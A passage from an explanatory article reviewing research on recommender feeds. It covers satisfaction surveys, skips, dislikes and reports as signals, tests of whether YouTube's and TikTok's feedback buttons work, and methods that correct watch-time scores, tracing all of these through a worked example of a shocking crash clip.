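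In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The improvement in ratings is good evidence that the predictions carried over to the live feed, though one would expect ratings to improve when the model is trained on them. The rise in engagement is more surprising, and suggests that the old ranking left out many videos that people would have both rated highly and reacted to.

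### Asking whether people would come back for more

*Retentive Relevance* describes a different survey at Meta, which asked people how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like the one they had just seen. Bakhshi and colleagues first tried the question on eight Americans, who thought aloud as they answered and mostly understood it as intended. The researchers then collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. For comparison, they also collected 58,872 answers about whether content matched the person's interests and 76,263 about whether a video was worth the person's time.

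Answers to the new question correlated with answers to the other two, at 0.63 for "worth your time" and 0.58 for matching interests. The 2025 preprint by Bakhshi and colleagues gave 95% confidence intervals of 0.71 to 0.75 and 0.66 to 0.70, neither of which contains its correlation. The version published in 2026 keeps the correlations and corrects the intervals to 0.61 to 0.65 and 0.56 to 0.60.

The survey answers had much less in common with behaviour. Bakhshi and colleagues measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and found that it was below 0.15 between the survey and each of the usual engagement signals. The preprint concluded that engagement alone can't reveal people's intentions. The published version is more careful and adds that surveys and behaviour are different kinds of measurement, which would lower the figure in any case.

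They then tested whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day. The baseline model already used data on the person's past 28 days, what they had done that day, and the video itself. The last two columns cover people with little history on the platform. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random person who returned above a random person who didn't.

| Model | Accuracy, everyone | AUC, everyone | Accuracy, little history | AUC, little history |
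|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| With intention to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With matching interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. Among people with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did. This answer may predict returns so well because it reflects people's habit of using the app as well as their opinion of the video. Someone who opens the app every morning could truthfully say they are likely to return and see more posts like a crash clip, whether or not they want to see them. The baseline includes past use, which should remove some of this effect, but probably not all of it.

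To use the survey in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the answer for any user and video. They counted the top two answers as a yes and the bottom two as a no, and left out the neutral ones. The predicted probability of a yes, p, then adjusts the ranking score:

- If p is above 0.76, add a fixed boost, α.
- If p is below 0.38, subtract β × (0.38 − p).
- Otherwise, leave the score alone.

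They chose the thresholds so that about 80% of boosts and about 60% of demotions would be correct. They therefore accepted that two in five demoted videos may be ones the user would have come back for. The penalty is small near the threshold, which limits the damage.

In the first worked example, the crash clip scored 2.05, the guitar lesson 1.7 and the joke 1.3. Suppose the model predicts a yes with probability 0.18 for the crash, 0.80 for the lesson and 0.60 for the joke, and the company sets α to 0.3 and β to 0.5 (all invented numbers). The crash loses 0.5 × 0.20 and falls to 1.95, the joke stays at 1.3, and the lesson rises to 2.0, which puts it first. With a boost of 0.2 instead of 0.3, the lesson would have stayed behind the crash, so even accurate predictions can leave the order unchanged if the company gives them little weight.

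Meta's live experiment ran for 14 days. The changes were statistically significant but mostly very small.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% (± 0.026) |
| Like rate | +0.169% (± 0.100) |
| Skip rate | −0.188% (± 0.085) |
| Reported content | −1.36% (± 0.11) |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% (± 1.3) |

Sessions rose by only three for every 10,000, and the margin of error nearly includes zero. The fall in complaints is much clearer, and is probably better evidence of whether people received fewer videos they didn't want. The effect on visits is tiny compared with how well survey answers predicted them, partly because the retention model used people's real answers, while the ranking has to use predicted ones. An answer can also predict a return visit that the video didn't cause. Bakhshi and colleagues note that a next-day model and a two-week experiment can't establish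 longer-term benefits to users.

### Keeping rare answers from being drowned

Kuaishou shows its satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of people who see it respond, which gives fewer than 100 answers per million views. If engineers simply added these answers to the training data, there would be more than 10,000 records of watching, skipping and liking for each one, and the answers would have almost no influence on the model.

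A ranking model contains many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts slightly after each batch of examples. In a system called EASQ, Li and colleagues added a small set of parameters that are trained on survey answers and that behavioural data can't change. Some are in a lightweight add-on to the model's lower layers, built with a technique called LoRA. The rest are in a separate group of small networks higher up, which predicts satisfaction. The main model can use the add-on's output, and the satisfaction networks can use the main model's output, but neither can change the other's parameters during this training.

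This protects the answers but doesn't make the main model follow them. To do that, Li and colleagues adapted direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on people's choices between two responses. The system takes two videos and adjusts the main model to more strongly favour the one with the better survey answer. It uses the satisfaction path as a reference point, so that a few answers don't push the main model too far. Both parts keep learning as new answers arrive. The feed ranks videos using only the main model's score.

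Kuaishou tested EASQ for seven days in two parts of its service, using 5.1% of its main traffic.

| Measure | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Likes | +0.497% | +0.243% |
| Forwards | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

Watch time rose along with satisfaction, so Kuaishou improved people's survey answers without reducing viewing. Li and colleagues also compared people's answers with their behaviour. People behaved more favourably than their own average towards videos they said they were satisfied with, and less favourably towards videos they said they were dissatisfied with. Behaviour is therefore informative about satisfaction, at least among people who stayed long enough to see the question. The survey models at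 Meta and TikTok depend on this link, since they predict answers largely from past behaviour.

Behavioural signals are least reliable when they disagree, as when someone watches a crash to the end but doesn't like, share or follow. In *Uncertainty as Remedy*, Shao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained another Kuaishou model to estimate its uncertainty about each video, mainly from such conflicts. They also measured how much the order implied by behaviour differed from the order implied by survey answers. Across 3 million samples, this difference had a correlation of 0.65 with the model's uncertainty. A company that can show only a limited number of surveys could reasonably show more of them where signals conflict, as long as it corrects for this oversampling when it calculates averages.

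### How far to trust the answers

Survey answers are scarce, which limits what a model can learn about any one person. Yu and colleagues could not check whether TikTok's survey model ranks videos correctly for each individual, because hardly anyone answers about enough videos. They checked it against reports and dislikes instead. In the 2024 workshop paper, one platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Several platforms also found that how well the same model worked varied between subjects, such as cats and politics. A model like this may learn that most people dislike crash clips and still misjudge the few who want them.

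People may also answer at random, a problem that Yu and colleagues acknowledge but leave to future work. Kuaishou offers "uncertain" as an option so that people don't have to guess. Random answers mostly make a model less accurate, and more data can partly fix this.

Sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with, because the company chooses the words. The workshop paper points out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Meta's preference for the question about returning raises a similar concern. That question best predicted whether people would come back, which is what Meta wants, but the test did not measure whether they were better off. If the company published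 the question and the share of people who gave each answer, outsiders could at least judge what it is measuring.

The objection that people give aspirational answers is weaker when they have just seen the video. Live experiments also count against it. If people had been praising videos they didn't really want, feeds that followed their answers should have lost viewers, but engagement rose at both Meta and Kuaishou. However, companies are more likely to publish experiments that went well, and a video can be both enjoyable to watch and easy to approve of. A survey model that raised satisfaction while watch time fell would be a harder test, because the company would have to decide which measure to trust.

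## Using skips, dislikes and reports as evidence

Most people who see a crash clip never receive a survey about it, but some swipe away, stop early, press a button such as dislike or report, or block whoever posted it. These negative signals range from swipes, which the system has to interpret, to reports, which are deliberate complaints.

Dislikes and reports are the clearest of these signals, but also the rarest. *Benefiting from Negative yet Informative Feedback by Contrasting Opposing Sequential Patterns* (Ivanova, Frolov and Vasilev, 2025) uses records from Kion, a film and television streaming service, where 40% of viewings ended within the first 15% of the running time. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) draws on a month of records from Kuaishou, where 21% of impressions produced no watch time, but only about 29% of users pressed "do not recommend"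 or "report" even once.

| Signal | What it can mean besides dislike | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Fast skip | The user has already seen the item, or doesn't want it now | About one impression in five on Kuaishou, if a skip means no watch time |
| Early exit | The user got what they needed, or something interrupted them | 40% of viewings on Kion, if early means the first 15% |
| Dislike | The user disagrees with the speaker, or the news is sad | Usually well under 1% of impressions |
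| "Not interested" | The user has had enough of the subject for today | At most 1 in 1,000 for most Kuaishou users, counting reports too |
| Mute or block | The user objects to the author but likes the subject | Rare, partly because one press usually settles the matter |
| Report | The user wants to silence an opponent, or to protect other people | On X, over a thousand times rarer than a like |

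Even a deliberate response such as pressing "not interested" doesn't show what the user objected to. Someone who presses it on a guitar lesson may dislike guitars, that teacher, or the poor sound.

### What people flag on Kuaishou

De Toni and colleagues kept only the users who had flagged at least one video by pressing either of the two buttons, which left 7,601 people and 56 million views. Of these people, 60% flagged at most one video in a thousand they saw, and 96% at most one in a hundred. The median user saw 4,623 videos in the month, so one in a thousand is fewer than five presses. Including the 71% of users who flagged nothing, about 88% of the whole sample flagged at most one video in a thousand.

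The researchers then compared how much of each video people had watched. The distribution was the same for flagged and unflagged videos, with one peak near zero and another near the full length. People watched some videos to the end and still asked not to see them, so the share watched did not predict whether someone would flag a video.

Users may have spent part of that viewing time looking for the button. Videos were most often only 7 to 12 seconds long, and flagging one took several taps, during which it may have kept playing. The result also seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that Kuaishou users behave less favourably than usual towards videos they call dissatisfying. But Li and colleagues compared each user's behaviour with that user's own average and looked at several kinds of behaviour, which is probably more informative than the share of a video watched.

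Some people saw the same video twice. Almost 9% of users flagged a video the second time they saw it but not the first. They watched these videos for an average of half a second the first time and nearly 11 seconds the second time, so most had probably skipped the video at first before they knew what it was. Kuaishou showed about 8% of users a video again after they had flagged it, which suggests that it did not always act on the complaint.

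### Setting a limit on unwanted videos

De Toni and colleagues propose using these rare flags to limit the share of unwanted videos in a feed. Their method, conformal risk control, works with any existing recommender without retraining. A company could, for example, aim for no more than 1% of recommended videos to be ones the user would flag.

1. A model gives every candidate video a score, which is higher if the user is more likely to want it.
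2. Engineers take records that the model has not trained on, build a list of 20 videos for each user, and calculate the share that the user flagged. They repeat this with higher and higher minimum scores.
3. They choose the lowest minimum score that satisfies the formula below.
4. In the live feed, the system drops candidates that score below the minimum. It fills the gaps with videos that the user has already seen, watched for long enough and not flagged.

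The formula is:

n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the number of held-out cases, R is the average share of flagged videos in their lists, and α is the limit. The extra term allows for the chance that the next case will be worse than the recorded ones. With 999 cases and a limit of 1%, R must be 0.90% or lower.

| Minimum score | Average share flagged in held-out lists | Meets the condition? |
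|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | No |
| 0.2 | 1.40% | No |
| 0.4 | 0.95% | No |
| 0.5 | 0.85% | Yes |

With these invented figures, the company would set the minimum at 0.5. It would reject 0.4 because, although 0.95% is below the limit, 999 cases are too few to be sure of so small a margin.

The expected share of flagged videos is then guaranteed to be at most 1%, however bad the model is, provided that future users and videos resemble the held-out ones and that raising the minimum score never increases the share flagged. This limit applies to the average across users, so one person's feed can still be much worse.

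With a bad model, meeting the guarantee can require removing items the user wants. If the score is predicted viewing time, the crash clip may have the highest score, and raising the minimum would remove the guitar lesson and the joke first. Removing the crash would then mean emptying the feed. De Toni and colleagues use a four-item example to prove that this can happen, which is why they add replacements.

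They tested the method on stored data from 5,657 Kuaishou users, with four different scoring models. The share of flagged videos stayed within the chosen limit for all four. Removing videos without replacing them sharply reduced ranking quality. Replacing them preserved more of it, but both versions lost some relevant new videos. Surprisingly, models trained on flags needed more replacements than models that ignored them, probably because there were too few flags to learn from.

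Replacement also depends on the assumption that nobody flags a video they previously watched for long enough without flagging. When the researchers reused every unflagged video, including those the user had skipped, the share of flagged videos exceeded the limit. When they reused only videos the user had previously watched for some time, the share fell back within the limit.

This requirement repeats the original mistake. The horrified viewer watched 20 seconds of a 30-second crash clip and pressed nothing, so the clip would count as a safe replacement even if the system required people to have watched half of it. The company could meet its limit and still show this viewer the crash again, because the limit applies to videos that people flag, and most people rarely flag videos.

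People who flag often also have too much influence on the minimum score. De Toni and colleagues found that, for people who rarely flag, the method changed feeds more than the limit required. They suggest calculating a separate minimum for each person who has provided enough data, but people who rarely flag are the least likely to have provided it.

### Why silence is neither approval nor dislike

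Suppose someone sees 1,000 videos, doesn't want 100 of them, and flags one of those 100. A model that treats every unflagged video as approved will mislabel the other 99 unwanted videos.

Ivanova and colleagues measured a related mistake, where a model treats everything a person watched as something they wanted. They used a standard set of film ratings and counted any rating below the median as negative. The table shows how often each model's top ten suggestions included the next film a person rated, split by whether that rating was positive or negative.

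| Model | Found the next film, rated well | Found the next film, rated badly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on every film | 16.8% | 18.4% |
| Standard, trained only on films rated well | 15.9% | 8.6% |
| New model, trained on both kinds separately | 17.2% | 9.9% |

The first model was slightly better at finding films that people would rate badly than films they would rate well. A test that counted only the successes in the first column would have missed this. Leaving out the badly rated films fixed most of the problem, and the new model's main advantage was finding more films people liked.

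The opposite mistake is to treat a missing like as a dislike. If the person who saw 1,000 videos liked 20 of them, inverting a model of likes to predict dislikes would label the other 980 as disliked, although only 100 were unwanted. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CONREC*, explain that a lack of positive feedback usually means someone is neutral. People's reasons for rejecting things are also not simply the reverse of their reasons for choosing them.

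Chen and Wu's team works at Alibaba, whose shopping app Taobao lets people mark products they don't want. The simplest response is to block the whole category, but in the team's example, a shopper who dislikes bulky shoes and wired headphones would then stop seeing any shoes or headphones. The team therefore trained a language model to predict which products a particular person will reject.

The researchers trained the model on a week of rejections rather than just the next one, because only 7% of next rejections belonged to the category that the person disliked most. Taobao had already filtered out much of what people had rejected before, so the next rejection depended heavily on what the system happened to show them. All the rejections over the following seven days covered more of people's main dislikes, at 18%. The researchers rewarded the model for predicting products similar to that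 week's rejections and penalised it for predicting products similar to those the person went on to like.

Another problem is that shoppers leave at least five times as many positive records as negative ones. Adding the positive records to an earlier language model reduced its success rate by 45%, because the model gave too little weight to the rejections. The new model trains on rejections alone before it receives any positive records.

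The new model correctly picked the rejected product from 20 that a shopper had seen that day 69.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for the best earlier model and 5% for guessing. Without a list to choose from, its 20 suggestions included one of the following week's rejections only 4.4% of the time. The model is therefore more useful for checking products that the system is about to show than for listing everything a shopper dislikes. The tests used past records, so they don't establish that shoppers would be happier with the filtered results.

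### Learning from many ambiguous skips

Skips are harder to interpret than dislikes but far more common. In *Beyond Positive Signals*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that recommenders usually base their predictions on a list of things the user clicked, bought or finished. At the Chinese technology company Tencent, they replaced half of that list with items the user had recently skipped or ignored, and marked each entry as positive or negative. The list stayed the same length, so the model needed almost no extra computing power.

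This improved predictions in all 15 combinations of five models and three datasets. AUC, the ranking measure in Meta's survey tests, rose by 1.9% to 9.6%. The gains depended on the marks being right. When the researchers assigned the positive and negative marks at random, the models did worse than with no skips at all.

A single skip is weak evidence, but a model can learn how much weight to give it. A skipped guitar lesson is more informative about another guitar lesson than about a cooking video, and Cheng and colleagues added a component that weighs skips this way for each candidate. In Tencent's advertising data, skips helped most with people who had taken at most one positive action, for whom the models had very little other information.

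However, these models predict behaviour, and in one of the datasets a reaction counts as positive if the person played the video for at least twice its length, and negative otherwise. By that rule, the crash clip, the guitar lesson and the joke in the first worked example were all negative, even though the user was glad to find the lesson. A horrified viewer who let the crash clip play twice would count as positive. A model that learned from skips might therefore become better at predicting who will keep watching crash clips.

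A skip or a missing click may also mean that the person never noticed the item. In work listed in the RecSys 2025 *Wednesday Poster Session*, another Taobao team filtered out impressions that people probably never noticed before training its model. The team also corrected for misleading clicks, and the click-through rate rose by 35.4% and 14.5% in two parts of the app's home page.

At the same conference, Raju and colleagues presented a case study of explicit negative feedback that TikTok collects through short surveys and prompts in the feed. They argue that even small feedback tools can improve the feed once the company has removed noise from the answers and modeled them. In a related TikTok paper in the RecSys session, reports fell by 2.51% and dislikes by 2.59% with a newer version of the company's survey model, while likes rose by 0.67%. The fall in reports is useful evidence because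 people make reports separately from the surveys used to train the model.

### Whether the buttons work

People who press a negative button often expect the feed to change quickly, as *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (2023) notes. In 2022 Mozilla, the organisation that makes the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube met that expectation. *Does This Button Work?* describes the experiment, in which 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded their recommendations.

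Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed* describes the extension, which added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the volunteer's group, or nothing in the control group. This design was sensible because people who reject videos probably differ from people who don't, and everyone who pressed the button, including those in the control group, had rejected a video. The extension recorded about 568 million recommendations, and the researchers reviewed 40,000 pairs of videos.

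Engadget gives the share of unwanted recommendations that each signal prevented.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even blocking a channel, the most effective option, let through more than half of the unwanted recommendations. One volunteer asked YouTube to stop recommending footage of the war in Ukraine and soon received even grislier footage, according to a Mozilla statement reposted in Slashdot's *Mozilla*. Blocking a channel probably worked best because the request is narrow and easy to follow. A dislike is vaguer, and YouTube may reasonably have treated some dislikes as complaints about one video rather than a whole subject.

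*When 'For You' Isn't For You*, a 2026 test of TikTok, found a much larger effect. The study ran the mobile app on simulated phones and copied the viewing history of one account, which had watched cooking videos, to several others. Two copies kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them within two seconds, and two watched them and then pressed "Not Interested". Each copy saw 200 more videos.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in its feed |
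|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

After the presses, the share of cooking videos was not significantly different from that in a feed without personalisation. The accounts had watched each video before pressing the button, so a press can outweigh a long viewing time, which is encouraging for viewers who watch a video because it horrifies them. In 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the button reduced unwanted videos significantly more than skipping did in ten runs and about as much in the other five.

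The effect did not always last. The researchers had some accounts start watching the subject again and compared them with accounts that continued to reject it. The subject came back in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button. For someone trying to avoid betting videos, watching them for one evening could bring some of them back.

The accounts were also far more persistent than most people. They pressed the button on every video they recognised as about the subject, nearly 5% of what they saw, whereas most Kuaishou users who flagged anything flagged at most 0.1%. TikTok's button is also hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video. This may partly explain why TikTok's button appears so much more effective than YouTube's did, although the two tests also differed in platform, year and method.

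YouTube has since changed its buttons. In December 2025 it was testing a single button for its short videos that combined "Dislike" and "Not interested", according to Android Authority's *YouTube is changing how the Dislike button works on Shorts* (2025). The test moved the button behind a three-dot menu. Net Influencer reports that YouTube then decided to retire the dislike button for short videos and introduce more detailed viewer feedback. YouTube now directs creators to likes and to how often people watch a video instead of swiping away, a measure on which a video that shocks people into staying does well.

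### The viewer who leaves no negative signal

The horrified viewer did not skip the crash clip or press anything, so the system had no negative signal to learn from. Adding skips to the ranking score can make the problem worse, because people skip gripping videos less often than useful ones.

Suppose the company subtracts the chance of a fast skip from each score in the first worked example. If that chance is 10% for the crash, 40% for the guitar lesson and 25% for the joke (all invented figures), the crash falls from 2.05 to 1.95, the lesson from 1.7 to 1.3 and the joke from 1.3 to 1.05. A skip penalty mostly duplicates the information the system already has from viewing time, so the crash's lead over the lesson nearly doubles, from 0.35 to 0.65.

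A "not interested" press provides new information, but presses are too rare to change the ranking at an ordinary weight. If the chance of a press is 0.1% for the crash video and 0.02% for the lesson, the penalty for a press would have to exceed 800 points for the lesson to rank first. That is more than 160 times the weight on a like, compared with about 86 times in X's August formula. With such a large weight, small errors in the predicted chance of a press would move videos up and down the feed.

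To get around this, De Toni and colleagues suggest that people could share their flags within trusted groups, such as friends, and that people who rarely use the feedback buttons could opt in. A friend's flag might then spare the horrified viewer the next crash video, but it might also hide the video from someone who drives along that road every day and wants to know what happened.

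## Building a score that does not reward time alone

The only data from the horrified viewer is 20 seconds of watch time, so a company that wants to stop recommending crash clips needs a better way to interpret those seconds. Most research addresses a narrower problem called duration bias, the distortion that arises because a video's length limits and shapes its watch time.

In the first worked example, the user watched 20 seconds of a 30-second crash clip, 12 seconds of a 60-second guitar lesson and 9 seconds of a 10-second joke. Raw watch time favours long videos, because even someone who loves the joke can watch only 10 seconds per play. Completion rate favours short videos, because the user would have to watch 54 seconds of the lesson to match the joke's 90%. Someone who watched 9 seconds of every video out of habit would complete 90% of the joke, 30% of the crash clip and 15% of the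 lesson.

### Comparing videos of similar length

Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, showed how duration bias can change which videos a platform shows. In more than 20 billion records from Kuaishou, people watched longer videos for longer. Over 11 months, as the company tried to raise watch time, its impressions shifted towards longer videos. This gave the model more data about long videos, which could strengthen the bias further.

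Their method, D2Q, has four steps:

1. Sort past views into groups by video length, with the same number of views in each group.
2. Replace each watch time with its percentile within the group. A view at the 80th percentile lasted longer than 80% of views of similarly long videos.
3. Train one model to predict this percentile for any user and video.
4. Convert the predicted percentile back into seconds, using the records for that group.

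The method worked best with about 30 groups. With that number, it correctly ranked pairs of videos seen by the same user by watch time 66.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a model that predicted seconds directly. In a 24-hour A/B test, watch time rose by 0.746%, while a typical improvement at Kuaishou is about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly, so people watched more without giving a clear sign that they liked the videos more.

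Because of the last step, the live system still ranked videos by predicted seconds, so a 60-second video at the 70th percentile could outrank a 10-second video at the 95th. D2Q made the predictions more accurate but kept the goal of maximising watch time. A company could skip the last step and rank by percentile instead, but that would be fair only if people like short and long videos equally on the whole. If most long videos on a platform are good lessons and most short ones are junk, the percentiles will not reflect that difference in quality.

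### Removing the seconds before a viewer loses interest

People also need a few seconds to find out that they don't want a video. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised Watch Time in Video Recommendation*, call this noisy watching. They found that Kuaishou users spent some time watching even the videos on which they pressed a "hate" button, and watched for longer when the video was longer.

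Their method, D2Co, treats the expected watch time as a mixture of two averages for videos of that length:

watch time = p × (average when interested) + (1 − p) × (average when not interested)

Here p is the chance that the user is interested. Rearranging gives:

p = (watch time − average when not interested) / (average when interested − average when not interested)

Suppose people watch 30-second videos for 21 seconds on average when they are interested and 3 seconds when they aren't. A 20-second view of the crash clip then scores (20 − 3)/(21 − 3), or 94%. When the two averages are close, a small error in either one changes the score a lot, so Zhao and colleagues also developed a version of the formula less sensitive to such errors.

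The data doesn't label which viewers were interested, so D2Co has to estimate the two averages from watch times alone. For videos of a given length, watch times usually form two clusters, one of early exits and one of nearly complete views. D2Co fits a bell curve to each cluster and treats the cluster with longer watch times as the interested viewers. A horrified viewer who watches most of a crash clip is therefore assumed to be interested. The method removes the few seconds people ordinarily spend finding out whether a video interests them, but not the 20 seconds someone might spend staring at a shocking one.

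The offline test had the same weakness. It measured how often a model ranked a video that interested a user above one that didn't. On the Kuaishou data, a simple model scored 58.4% when trained on raw watch time, 62.6% on completion rate and 65.3% on D2Co. But users rarely state their interest, so the researchers had to define it by watch time. They counted a user as interested if they finished a video of up to 18 seconds or watched a longer one for more than 18 seconds. By that definition, the user was interested in the crash but not in the lesson or the joke.

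In a week-long test on video feeds in Huawei's browser, completion rates rose by an average of 4.81%. Mean watch time rose by 1.31%, although the daily results ranged from a 4% fall to a 7.43% rise.

### Estimating how long someone would have watched

A finished video poses another problem. Two people may both watch a 30-second video to the end, one of whom has had enough while the other would have watched for another minute. The record shows 30 seconds for both. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time*, tried to estimate how long each person would have watched if the video had been long enough. They call this the counterfactual watch time:

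observed watch time = the smaller of the counterfactual watch time and the video's length

In data from Kuaishou and WeChat, people who finished a longer video were more likely to like or forward it than people who finished a shorter one. The researchers conclude that finishing a short video is weaker evidence of interest. This is plausible, though a longer video also gives people more time to like or forward it.

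The model learns differently from finished and unfinished views. If a viewer stopped early, the model should predict the time at which they stopped. If they reached the end, it only has to predict a time at least as long as the video. Medical researchers use the same approach for patients who are still alive when a study ends, since they know only that those patients survived at least that long.

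To turn time into interest, the model assumes that each further second of a video is worth less to the viewer than the last, while the cost of a second stays the same. The viewer stops when the next second is no longer worth its cost:

counterfactual watch time = (initial reward per second / cost per second) − 1

If each second of watching counts as a loss of 1 unit, someone who stops the crash clip after 20 seconds must have started with a reward of 21 units per second. For the lesson, which the user left after 12 seconds, the starting reward is 13. The model therefore gives the crash a higher interest score, because it assumes that viewers are rational and stop at the moment that benefits them most. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of two selves describes people who don't fit this assumption, because their impulsive self keeps watching after they have stopped benefiting. Zhao and colleagues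 acknowledge that their method can't easily measure how much someone dislikes a video, and say they were more concerned with videos that people like.

The method raised mean watch time by 2.9% in a one-week test on a large commercial platform. It matters most where people finish many videos, as on WeChat, where 45.5% of the recorded views were complete. The user in the example finished none of the three videos, so the counterfactual watch times are the same as the actual ones, 20, 12 and 9 seconds.

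### Comparing each view with what is usual

Length is only one reason why watch times differ. Some people let most videos play to the end, and others swipe away within seconds. Popular videos may also hold everyone longer than obscure ones. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, developed a method at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that corrects for all of these at once by giving each view two percentiles:

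- The video-side percentile compares the view with everyone else's views of the same video. All of them share the same length, creator and popularity, so none of these can affect the comparison.
- The user-side percentile compares the view with the same person's other views. Because a person watches videos of many lengths, the method first sorts these into a few groups by length, for example four.

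The system converts each percentile into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It then combines the two positions and converts the result back into a percentile. With equal weights, which ByteDance used in its live system, the formula is:

combined position = (user-side position + video-side position) / √2

For example, the 90th and 80th percentiles are 1.28 and 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. Adding 1.28 and 0.84 and dividing by √2 gives 1.50, which is the 93rd percentile. The result is higher than either input because the formula treats them as separate pieces of evidence, which overstates the evidence because both come from the same viewing.

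Percentiles are unreliable when there are few views to compare. In the public Kuaishou dataset that Liu and colleagues used, a tenth of users and a tenth of videos had no more than ten recorded views each. In their offline tests, they therefore gave more weight to whichever had more data, the user or the video.

The combined method predicted watch time in that dataset with an average error of 18.1 seconds, compared with 19.8 for D2Q and 20.3 for the counterfactual method using the same type of network. ByteDance then tested three versions on a large short-video platform.

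| Measure | User side only | Video side only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active days | +0.023% | +0.016% | +0.029% |
| Watch time | +0.253% | +0.056% | +0.325% |
| Videos watched | +0.045% | +0.255% | +0.074% |
| Videos finished | +1.330% | +0.753% | +1.113% |
| Skip rate | −0.435% | −0.189% | −0.864% |

Every measure in this table is a form of engagement. The fall in skips suggests that fewer people rejected videos immediately, but a feed with more gripping videos would also have fewer skips.

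Habit can also distort predictions of how satisfied users will be. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes how YouTube corrects these predictions for how familiar someone is with a creator or genre. In tests, people spent a larger share of their time on videos new to them, and total watch time stayed level or rose slightly.

Some recent work still aims only to predict watch time more accurately. *DADF* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the output of Kuaishou's existing watch-time model by a correction factor. If the model predicts 20 seconds and the factor is 0.7, the new prediction is 14 seconds. The correction raised average time spent per device by 0.649% in the main ranking stage, and Kuaishou now uses it for all its traffic. The researchers use "debiasing" to mean correcting predictable errors in the number of seconds. If the old model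 had underestimated how long people stare at crashes, fixing the error would move crashes up the feed.

### The crash clip after every correction

The table applies each method to the three videos, using invented percentiles. The D2Co calculation also assumes that interested viewers watch a 60-second video for 37 seconds on average and uninterested viewers for 7 seconds. For 10-second videos, the assumed averages are 10 and 2 seconds.

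| Score | Crash clip | Guitar lesson | Joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile among videos of similar length | 85 | 35 | 75 |
| Chance of interest according to D2Co | 94% | 17% | 88% |
| Counterfactual watch time | 20 s | 12 s | 9 s |
| User-side percentile | 90 | 40 | 70 |
| Video-side percentile | 80 | 45 | 60 |
| Both percentiles combined | 93 | 39 | 71 |

The crash clip comes first in every row, and the lesson, the only video the user was glad to find, comes last in all but one. The user watched the crash clip for 20 seconds, which is unusually long compared with other 30-second videos, so the clip's length does not explain its watch time. Comparing it only with videos of the same length makes the crash clip stand out more.

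The video-side percentile can remove some of the effect of shock. If nearly everyone watches the crash for about 20 seconds, this user's 20 seconds are ordinary for that clip, and the percentile might be 50 instead of 80. The combined score would then fall from 93 to 82, which would still rank the crash first. The percentile would have to fall to about 30 for the joke to move just ahead. But many people probably swipe away from a crash at once, and every early exit raises the percentile of those who stay.

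The same comparison also removes differences in quality between videos, which a feed should keep. Each video's views average about the 50th percentile by construction, whether the video is excellent or worthless. The method can find people who watch a video for longer than others do, but the video-side percentile can't show that most people would be glad to see it.

None of these scores can distinguish the horrified viewer from someone who drives along that road every day, if both watched for 20 seconds and have similar viewing habits. The scores don't measure valence, which here means whether the viewer welcomed the video. A system can learn that only from behaviour that differs between viewers who did and viewers who didn't.

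### Separating watching from liking

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) describes an early attempt to build such a score on Twitter. Its model treats a post's value to a user as a hidden quantity, and treats clicks, likes, shares and other actions as imperfect signs of it. To tie this quantity to what users actually value, the model needs one trusted signal for which the company knows the chance that the user valued the post. A button that people press almost only on posts they don't value could be such a signal. The researchers applied the model to data from millions of Twitter users.

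YouTube has since built a more elaborate system for Shorts. Chang and colleagues call it the Factorized Latent Value Model. "Latent" means hidden, and "factorized" means that the model divides the hidden value into three parts, called factors:

| Factor | What it should capture |
|---|---|
| Consumption | How much the user will watch |
| Active response | How likely the user is to react at all |
| Valence | Whether the reaction will be favourable |

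For each video YouTube might show someone, the model estimates the three factors from data it already has about the user, the video and the situation. It uses them to predict what the user will do, such as finish the video, like it, dislike it or give a certain survey answer. Training adjusts the factors to improve these predictions.

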